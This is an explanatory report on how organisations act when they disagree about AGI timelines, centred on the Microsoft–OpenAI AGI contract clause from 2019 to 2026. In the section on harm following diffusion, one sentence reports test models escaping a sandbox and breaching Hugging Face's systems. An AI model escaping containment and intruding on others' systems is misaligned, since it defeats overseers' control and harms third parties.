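# How organisations and business partners act when they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive

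## What people disagree about, and which decisions depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Companies that build AI plan around when they expect AGI to arrive, as do the companies that finance them, rent them computers or resell their products. Those expectations differ by decades, and some people think AGI is already here. People who disagree this much often work in the same company or have signed the same contract, and they still have to decide together how many chips to order, which research to fund and what to tell the public.

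People disagree about three things: what counts as AGI, when technology that meets a given definition will exist, and how soon afterwards it will earn money or cause harm. They often argue about one while thinking of another. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They conclude that differing definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement, but that a good deal remains. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

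### A timeline is a spread of probabilities

A timeline is a person's or group's expectation of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually give it as a single year, which leaves out most of what a planner needs. A fuller statement gives probabilities for several dates, such as a 10% chance by the end of 2029 and a 40% chance by the end of 2033. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level.

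Take two invented colleagues at an AI company in December 2026, Ruth and Tomas, who have the same median date.

| Chance that AGI arrives by the end of | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2% | 25% |
| 2031 | 10% | 38% |
| 2034 | 50% | 50% |
| 2037 | 90% | 58% |
| 2045 | 99% | 70% |

Ruth and Tomas both answer 2034 when someone asks them for a date, so the minute-taker will record that they agree. Suppose the company needs a safeguard in place before AGI arrives, such as a network secure enough to keep thieves from copying its best model, and the safeguard takes three years to build. Work that starts in January 2027 ends in December 2029. Ruth can delay the project by two years, spend the money elsewhere, and still see only a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the safeguard is ready. Tomas should start at once. Even then he sees a 25% chance of being late, so he may also want a cruder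 version that is ready within a year.

The company is also considering a data-centre loan that it can repay only if it has AGI to sell by the end of 2037. If sales begin as soon as AGI exists, Ruth sees a 90% chance of repaying and would probably sign. Tomas sees a 58% chance and would ask for a smaller loan or a right to withdraw. He therefore acts quickly on the safeguard but is cautious about the loan, which may look inconsistent to a colleague who knows only his median date.

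### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter has long defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted this definition when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the exchange from a report in The New Stack and concluded that AGI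 had become a marketing term.

Seven weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, still thought AGI had not arrived. He expects it within two to three years, according to a Wall Street Journal profile cited in *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a demanding test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Brockman and Hassabis could agree about every task that Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

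Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, avoids some of this trouble by using a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On this scale, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds have managed, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and artificial superintelligence goes beyond that.

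Forecasts can change substantially with the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like a similar target, was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the economic deployment that full automation would require. They also note that a change of framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even within one definition. A better definition may not end the disagreement, because researchers also contest the underlying ideas of intelligence and generality, as a long list of work collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) shows. Partners who need to use the term "AGI" in a contract have to write their own definition.

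### When the technology arrives

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about the date. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, which The Decoder reported, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's range of two to three years ends in 2029, and his standard looks closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. On these figures, two founders of the same laboratory differ by several years, though their definitions do not match exactly and Legg may have changed his dates since the interview. According to the profile, Hassabis's range earlier in 2026 was three to five years, but Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different earlier figures.

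People outside the companies expect advanced AI to arrive much later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events. Its AGI question, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), uses a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

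Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These figures appear to show how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. They also leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that chance included, a forecaster who held all the median answers would give roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median date would be some years after 2050.

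The question is also indirect, because panelists must predict what the panel will think. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier post, *Introducing LEAP*, over an error involving a question of that form. In that post's early results, experts already disagreed widely about the speed of change.

A planner has to decide how much weight to give the panel and how much to give the laboratory founders. The recent record favours the founders, at least over short periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to expect what the leaders promised in six months to arrive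 in six to eighteen.

One of the panel's answers fits this pattern. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The panel's estimate of 2050 is late, and it is also old by now, because the panel answered four months before Astra came out.

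The founders' good record comes from forecasts a year or two ahead, so it doesn't prove them right about AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate the long-range ones. Company leaders also raise money on their expectations. Still, the record supports taking dates before 2030 seriously in any plan, without treating them as settled.

### How soon money or harm follows

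Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use and revenue after it exists. Some people expect slow change because they think diffusion will be slow, not because they doubt the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In medicine, for example, they think AI may well speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat such bottlenecks as something to work on, and ask whether drug testing could become faster too. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which claims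 that use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

Even a modest lag between AGI's arrival and its adoption can upset a plan. In the data-centre loan example, suppose customers need three years to adopt AGI on the scale that repayment requires. The company can then repay by the end of 2037 only if AGI arrives by the end of 2034, and both colleagues put the chance of that at 50%. The lag therefore lowers the chance that AGI arrives in time by eight percentage points on Tomas's forecast and by forty on Ruth's. Ruth was ready to sign, but the company could go bankrupt even if her forecast is wrong by only a year or two.

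AI can cause harm at a different time from when it earns revenue, because harm may not require customers. According to Fried, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was still testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company may therefore reasonably expect AI to do damage soon, even if it expects revenue to come slowly.

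Large effects may also arrive before AGI does. The LEAP panelists forecast where AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' effects on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, and another 35% that it would rank higher, with agriculture or the rise of humans. Yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap between 70% and 20% is too wide to come only from comparing an average with a median. Many of these experts evidently expect AI to change society a great deal without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

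### When a difference in dates changes a decision

Many decisions don't depend on when people expect advanced AI to arrive. A manager who expects AGI in 2029 and one who expects it in 2049 have no reason to disagree about a subscription they can cancel each month. Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue regardless of timelines, and that adjustments for workers can wait until effects on jobs and productivity are observed.

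The expected arrival date of advanced AI matters for decisions with a long lead time, which is the time between deciding to build something, such as a data centre or a safeguard, and having it ready. AI companies usually reserve computing power a year or more ahead, so they must choose how much to reserve before they know what their models will be able to do or what customers will pay. The date also matters for decisions that nobody can undo. For example, a company can withdraw a product that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model that the public has downloaded.

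The other common case is a contract term that expires when AGI arrives. Some of Microsoft's rights under its contracts with OpenAI once worked this way. A partner with such rights who expects AGI in 2028 expects about two years of use, while one who expects it in 2045 expects nearly twenty. The same clause is therefore worth very different amounts to two sides who disagree about the date, and its value depends as much on how the contract defines AGI as on when AGI arrives.

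An organisation's actions are only weak evidence of what it expects. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because their aims, constraints or tolerance for risk differ. They give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist weighing security against innovation. Similarly, a company that buys few chips may expect AGI to arrive late, or may expect it early but lack the money to buy more.

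Organisations that cannot agree on when advanced AI will arrive respond in four main ways. Some bet on one date and arrange everything around it, which works well if the date is right. Others hedge by choosing a plan that does tolerably well whether AI arrives early or late, but is not the best plan for either case. Some proceed in stages, committing part of the money or work now and deciding on the rest as evidence comes in. The fourth way is to tie action to a trigger, an event that creates a duty or a right, such as a declaration, a test result or a share listing.

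People who agree to act on a trigger don't need to agree on a date, but they must still agree on what counts as the event, and the event has to come early enough to leave time to act. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. If Ruth and Tomas's company waited for either of those before starting its three-year safeguard, it would be relying on AGI still being at least three years away at that point.

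## Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract that changed at AGI

From July 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies kept their contracts private, and outsiders learned many of the terms through Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and also sued Microsoft. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that they are a partial record which Musk's side selected to support its claims. Other terms come from company statements, and some of the most important come only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

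### Microsoft's doubts, 2016 to 2018

Microsoft was at first a supplier to OpenAI. In 2016 OpenAI was a small nonprofit laboratory that rented computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft wanted to win the account for its own cloud business, Azure. It sold OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). A Microsoft slide deck from that August lists the reasons, among them a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics chips and the chance to recruit developers and startups. None of these reasons required a view about when AGI would arrive.

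In August 2017 Altman asked for much more. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2 against the best human teams. Altman thought this would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only a part. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, emailed colleagues about the request, writing that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, but that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of "some big AGI breakthroughs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, replied that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI".

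Shum's reply is weak evidence of when he expected AGI, though it has become the best-known line in the thread. He was describing a visit from a year earlier and ruled out only an immediate breakthrough, so he could have expected AGI in ten years or in a hundred. Microsoft declined because of the cost. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, told Nadella that the price "frankly makes it a non-starter". OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

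The executives were still uneasy about letting OpenAI go. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning chips that it could rent from anyone. But he also noted that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very fast, and he feared that it would "storm off to Amazon in a huff". Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for AWS, disparage Azure and then produce a big innovation that Microsoft's competitor would share. An executive could fear this without expecting AGI, simply by thinking that OpenAI might invent something valuable while it was Amazon's customer. The fear didn't persuade Microsoft to pay what Altman was asking.

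### The 2019 contract

Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. By then OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to its technology.

Judging by the emails, competition with Google seems to have changed Microsoft's mind more than any new belief about AGI did. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its work on large language models looked more promising than the alternatives. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would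 earn far more from selling it computing than from the capped return on its investment. She also doubted that the cap mattered much, since it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, planned explicitly for AGI. In a term sheet from August 2018, they advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation, because nobody could be sure what money would be for once AGI existed (an exhibit described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). OpenAI announced the deal in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI to support us building beneficial AGI* (2019), saying it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing, because building its own product would mean changing its focus.

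The exact definition of AGI in the contract became public only at the trial. It repeats the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, requiring a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). In the July 2019 announcement, Brockman had instead described AGI as a system that masters a field of study to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one person could. A system that did most office work better and more cheaply than people might meet the contract's definition but fall far short of Brockman's.

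Only OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat or vote, could decide that the company had reached AGI. The board reportedly had to decide in good faith, which generally means that it must honestly believe what it declares. Microsoft would therefore have had trouble overturning a declaration merely by showing that the board was mistaken.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), which follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements, the programmer Simon Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void at AGI. GeekWire describes a narrower loss, in which a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Nadella's testimony supports the narrower version. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from it that Microsoft's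 first agreements gave the company no interest in technology OpenAI developed after AGI. The narrower version also fits the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI offered to license only its pre-AGI technology. On this reading, Microsoft could have kept selling the older models, but its competitors might soon have had better ones.

The contract also limited Microsoft's ability to develop an alternative to OpenAI's models. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030. OpenAI indirectly confirmed a restriction of this kind when it later announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". A declaration of AGI before 2030 could have left Microsoft without OpenAI's newest models, after years in which it had no right to build an equivalent.

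Two accounts, both from unnamed people, suggest why Microsoft accepted the clause. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (2025) reports that executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. According to The Wall Street Journal, some Microsoft executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable. An executive who thought so could have expected AGI quite soon and signed anyway, trusting that no court would let OpenAI's board end a licence on so vague a ground. Both views made the clause seem low-risk, and different executives may have held each. The accounts date from 2025, when Microsoft was trying to get rid of the clause, so hindsight may have coloured them.

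Microsoft did obtain one protection unrelated to AGI. Major decisions about the for-profit company, including any change to its structure, needed approval from investors who had put in a majority of the money. Microsoft had put in 85%, so it could block any such change by itself. Six years later, it used this veto to bargain over the AGI clause.

### The profit test of 2023

In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion, bringing the total to about $13 billion. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her Microsoft would keep investing only if OpenAI met a revenue target of $100 million in 2022. Nadella worried that Microsoft would become dependent on OpenAI. In April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, recalling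 how Microsoft had outgrown IBM, the partner that gave it its start. At the trial he called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers.

The 2023 investment added another definition to the contract, "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises a report in The Information, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI was capable of generating the maximum profits that investors could claim under the cap. OpenAI did not need to have earned those profits already, but Microsoft had to approve the board's method for reaching its conclusion.

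The Information put this threshold at about $100 billion in December 2024 and at $92 billion in 2025. The first figure is the total for all of OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, and the second is Microsoft's part of that total. The difference leaves about $8 billion for the other investors, but this estimate is unreliable because the $100 billion figure is approximate.

In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the company's board to expect a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI, GeekWire reported from the trial. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the same figure as a target in Microsoft's planning documents. The court documents confirm the figure but not its link to the definition of AGI. The evidence for that link still comes from unnamed sources and from documents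 that OpenAI gave to investors.

The threshold for sufficient AGI also rose over time, so the longer OpenAI waited, the more profitable its AI would have to look to qualify. According to a footnote in Smith's memo, the return would increase by 20% a year from 2025. One increase would take it from $92 billion to about $110 billion, and four would take it to about $191 billion.

The test concerned profits that a system could make in future, so applying it required forecasts, even though profit appears more objective than "most economically valuable work". Somebody had to predict how quickly customers would adopt the system, what they would pay and how soon competitors would force down the price. Two partners could agree on everything the system could do and still give very different answers because they disagreed about how fast it would spread. OpenAI's own accounts would not have settled the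 matter either. At the end of 2024 the company was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

It is less clear how the profit test fitted with the 2019 definition. According to the 2024 report that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only" when its systems could generate the profits. On that reading, the board could have done little without Microsoft, which had to approve the method. According to the 2025 account, the profit test was an addition, and the board could still declare AGI by itself. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI alone could decide. Microsoft's conduct favours this version too, because it probably would not have bargained so hard in 2025 to remove a power it could already block.

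In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor. Murati called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Over the following weekend Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's staff, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion, and Altman returned within days. The dismissal had nothing to do with the AGI clause, but it showed how suddenly the board could act. The same board had the power to declare AGI, so even an executive who expected AGI in 2050 had reason to worry about a much earlier declaration.

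### The dispute of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would convert its for-profit company into an ordinary one, without a cap on investors' returns. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion being complete by the end of 2025.

Microsoft used the occasion to ask for the removal of the AGI clause and for access to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and asked to reduce the 20% share of its revenue that it was paying Microsoft. Microsoft could wait, because if the talks failed it would keep its existing rights unless OpenAI's board declared AGI. Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration.

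People around Altman reportedly thought that OpenAI could soon declare AGI, and Altman suggested that it was near. Nadella dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He argued that the real test would be the world economy growing 10% a year, roughly three times the usual rate.

Much of this disagreement was about what counts as AGI rather than when it will arrive. Altman defined it by what a system can do, while Nadella looked for effects on the whole economy, which would come only after companies had adopted the system widely, if at all. Nadella could have accepted every claim OpenAI made about its next model and still denied that his test was close to being met. Each man's definition also suited his company. An early declaration of AGI would have ended rights that Microsoft wanted to keep, and a test based on world growth would have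 postponed that declaration for years. Their public remarks are therefore poor evidence of what either man privately expected.

Wired reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had held back an internal research paper that sorted AI systems into five levels of ability, partly because of its talks with Microsoft. The scale might have narrowed the gap between the two companies by giving them a shared description of progress. But the contract rewarded OpenAI for not committing to a precise definition, and Microsoft could have used a published scale to contest a declaration of AGI, for example by pointing out that OpenAI's best model was only at the second level.

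The companies discussed a compromise that would have replaced AGI in the clause with artificial superintelligence, but they did not adopt it. The change would have moved the trigger further into the future without making it easier to recognise.

Microsoft and OpenAI also disagreed about how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, which advised Microsoft, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, arrived at $353 billion. Advisers in a negotiation usually favour their clients, so the gap is weak evidence that the two companies disagreed about timelines. OpenAI's valuation when the deal closed was $500 billion.

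### October 2025: a panel to verify AGI

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out the new terms the companies signed on 28 October 2025. Microsoft approved the conversion and ended up with a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

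OpenAI kept the power to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI did not name the members in its statement or say how the companies would choose them, what evidence they would examine or how long they might take. The panel addressed Microsoft's fear of a premature declaration but did not make the definition clearer, so its members would have had to apply the same vague wording that Altman and Nadella had disagreed about.

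More importantly, a declaration of AGI now had fewer consequences. Microsoft obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut it off from the newest products. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power, but OpenAI described these as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the day.

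Some of Microsoft's rights would still end at AGI. Its licence would stop being exclusive, and Azure would no longer be the only cloud through which outside developers could reach OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. These research rights also covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. So if OpenAI kept its strongest model for its own researchers, Microsoft could lose access to it at AGI while keeping its rights to everything OpenAI sold.

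OpenAI also had to keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so Microsoft's one-fifth share would be more than $4 billion a year if all of that revenue counted. OpenAI therefore still had a strong financial reason to want an early verdict, and Microsoft had one to want a late verdict. OpenAI added that it would make the payments over a longer period, which reduced the immediate burden but didn't remove the conflict.

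Removing the cap on returns in October 2025 also left the profit test without a threshold, at least in its original form. The test had defined "sufficient AGI" as the ability to generate the maximum profits that investors could claim, and there was no longer a maximum.

### April 2026: fixed dates

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said publicly that their own relationship had not changed. *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. The definition and the process stayed in place for another two months.

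OpenAI announced the amendment on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. It continues to share revenue with Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The word AGI does not appear in the announcement.

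Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. The phrase covers only the revenue share, and the statement does not mention the expert panel or the rights to research. In September 2026, Brockman said that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's broader reading.

The companies did not publish the size of the cap, but GeekWire cites a report by The Information that puts it at $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. If payments count from the date of the amendment, OpenAI would need to average about $41 billion of revenue a year to reach it before the end of 2030, roughly twice its 2025 revenue.

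The effect of the change depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. If it had done so in 2028, OpenAI's obligation to share revenue would have ended that year under the October terms, but under the April terms it continues until 2030 or the cap. If the panel had instead verified AGI in 2045, OpenAI would have owed a share of its revenue for almost two decades under the October terms, whereas the payments now stop after 2030 at the latest. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for a limit on how long it might have to pay Microsoft. Both companies can now estimate what the arrangement is worth without predicting when AGI will arrive, although they still have to predict OpenAI's sales.

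The table sets out the main terms at each stage.

| Terms agreed | Who decided whether AGI existed | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board, in good faith | Commercial licence, for technology from before AGI | Capped return on the investment | Court exhibit for the definition of AGI; company statement and testimony for the limit on the licence; press reports for the good-faith standard |
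| January 2023 | OpenAI's board; for "sufficient AGI", Microsoft also had to approve the method | As before, with an end date of 2030 | Capped return ($92 billion expected), and by 2025 a 20% share of revenue | Court exhibit for the $92 billion; unnamed sources for the profit test, the end date and the 20% |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared it and an expert panel verified it | Models and products through 2032, even after AGI; research until AGI or through 2030 | Share of revenue until the panel verified AGI | Company statement |
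| April 2026 | No longer affects the payments | Models and products through 2032, without exclusivity | Share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap | Company statement; unnamed sources for the $38 billion cap |

The April amendment was mainly a bargain over sales rights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI became free to sell through Amazon, the company Microsoft's executives had feared losing OpenAI to in 2018. In their announcement, the companies named greater predictability as one benefit of the new terms. They did not say they now agreed about AGI, and the new terms left them little need to agree about it.

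Microsoft has used its new freedom, and by June 2026 it was presenting its own advanced models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). This was close to what Gates had recommended in 2019. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft still recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of the period, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Microsoft did not disclose how much of this was profit, but the revenue supports Hood's expectation that OpenAI would be a valuable customer whether or not it built AGI.

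The amendment came four months before Brockman told reporters that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. If OpenAI had formally declared this under the October 2025 terms, the declaration would have gone to the expert panel. Microsoft's exclusive licence, its access to OpenAI's research and several billion dollars a year would have depended on the panel's verdict.

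## Why partners who disagree can still sign, and how Amazon's deal with OpenAI differed

Executives who doubted that AGI would arrive had little reason to object to Microsoft's 2019 clause, while OpenAI's leaders, who planned for AGI, could value the same rights highly. Economists call an agreement a contingent contract if what one side owes or receives depends on a future event. The sale of a small company often includes one. Suppose the founder expects sales to double within three years and the buyer doesn't. They may not agree on a fixed price, but the buyer can offer a modest sum now and more if sales double. Both can sign because they disagree about whether the second payment will ever be due.

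### How disagreement makes room for a deal

In an invented example, a cloud company holds rights to an AI laboratory's future technology. The rights will be worth $100 billion if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and nothing otherwise. The cloud company puts the chance of AGI by then at 5%, and the laboratory puts it at 60%. The example leaves out interest and assumes for now that neither company minds risk.

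The cloud company expects to lose $5 billion on average if it gives up the rights, which is 5% of $100 billion. The laboratory expects to gain $60 billion. Any price between those two figures, a $55 billion range, therefore suits both companies. Instead of cash, the laboratory could offer cheap shares, large orders for computing, or an exclusive licence to the models it builds before AGI.

Suppose the cloud company's engineers try the laboratory's newest model and raise their estimate to 40%. The lowest price the company will accept rises to $40 billion. The laboratory will still pay up to $60 billion, so the gap between the two prices shrinks from $55 billion to $20 billion. If the engineers' estimate reached 60%, the gap would disappear, so partners who come to agree about the date may no longer have a reason to trade.

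A change of mind after signing causes a different problem. If the cloud company had sold the rights for $20 billion when its estimate was 5%, it would now believe it had received half of what they were worth. It would want to reopen the contract, and the laboratory would have no reason to agree. Microsoft's attempt to remove the AGI clause in 2025 may partly reflect such a change, although no public document shows one. Microsoft could also have come to dislike the clause without changing its mind about AGI.

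### Why a sceptic may still fight an AGI clause

In the example so far, the cloud company loses its rights when AGI arrives. Under Microsoft's contract, the event that mattered was a declaration by OpenAI's board that AGI had arrived. A board can make that declaration wrongly, or fail to make it when AGI exists.

Suppose the invented laboratory's board has the same power, and the cloud company's estimate is again 5%. If AGI arrives by 2030, the company sees a 90% chance that the board will declare it. If AGI doesn't arrive, the company sees a 20% chance of a declaration anyway, because the directors may make an honest mistake or may stand to profit. The chance of a correct declaration is therefore 5% × 90%, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 95% × 20%, or 19%. The total chance of a declaration is 23.5%, nearly five times the chance that AGI arrives.

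A mistaken declaration would cost the cloud company less than a correct one, because the company would lose only its rights to ordinary models. If those rights are worth $50 billion, the company's average loss is $4.5 billion from correct declarations and $9.5 billion from mistaken ones, or $14 billion in total, so about two-thirds of the loss comes from cases where nobody has built AGI. An executive who was certain that AGI would not arrive by 2030 would still expect to lose $10 billion on average, and could reasonably give up a good deal of money and goodwill to remove the clause.

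By the same arithmetic, the cloud company's average loss would fall from $14 billion to about $5.5 billion if an independent panel confirmed every correct declaration but reduced the chance of a mistaken one from 20% to 2%. That is close to what the company would lose if the clause depended on AGI's arrival alone. Microsoft obtained a panel of this sort in October 2025. A company that fights an AGI clause may therefore be far more worried about its partner's judgement or motives than about AGI.

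### Whether the gains are real

The table shows how many billions of dollars each company gains or loses from the simple sale at a price of $30 billion.

| | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If it doesn't | Average, if the chance is 5% | Average, if the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | −70 | +30 | +25 | −30 |
| Laboratory | +70 | −30 | −25 | +30 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

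The cloud company expects to gain $25 billion based on the 5% forecast, and the laboratory expects to gain $30 billion based on the 60% forecast. These expected gains add up to the $55 billion of room for a deal, but the companies will never make that money between them, because whatever happens, one gains exactly what the other loses. A shareholder with equal stakes in both would gain nothing from the sale and would bear a share of both companies' legal costs.

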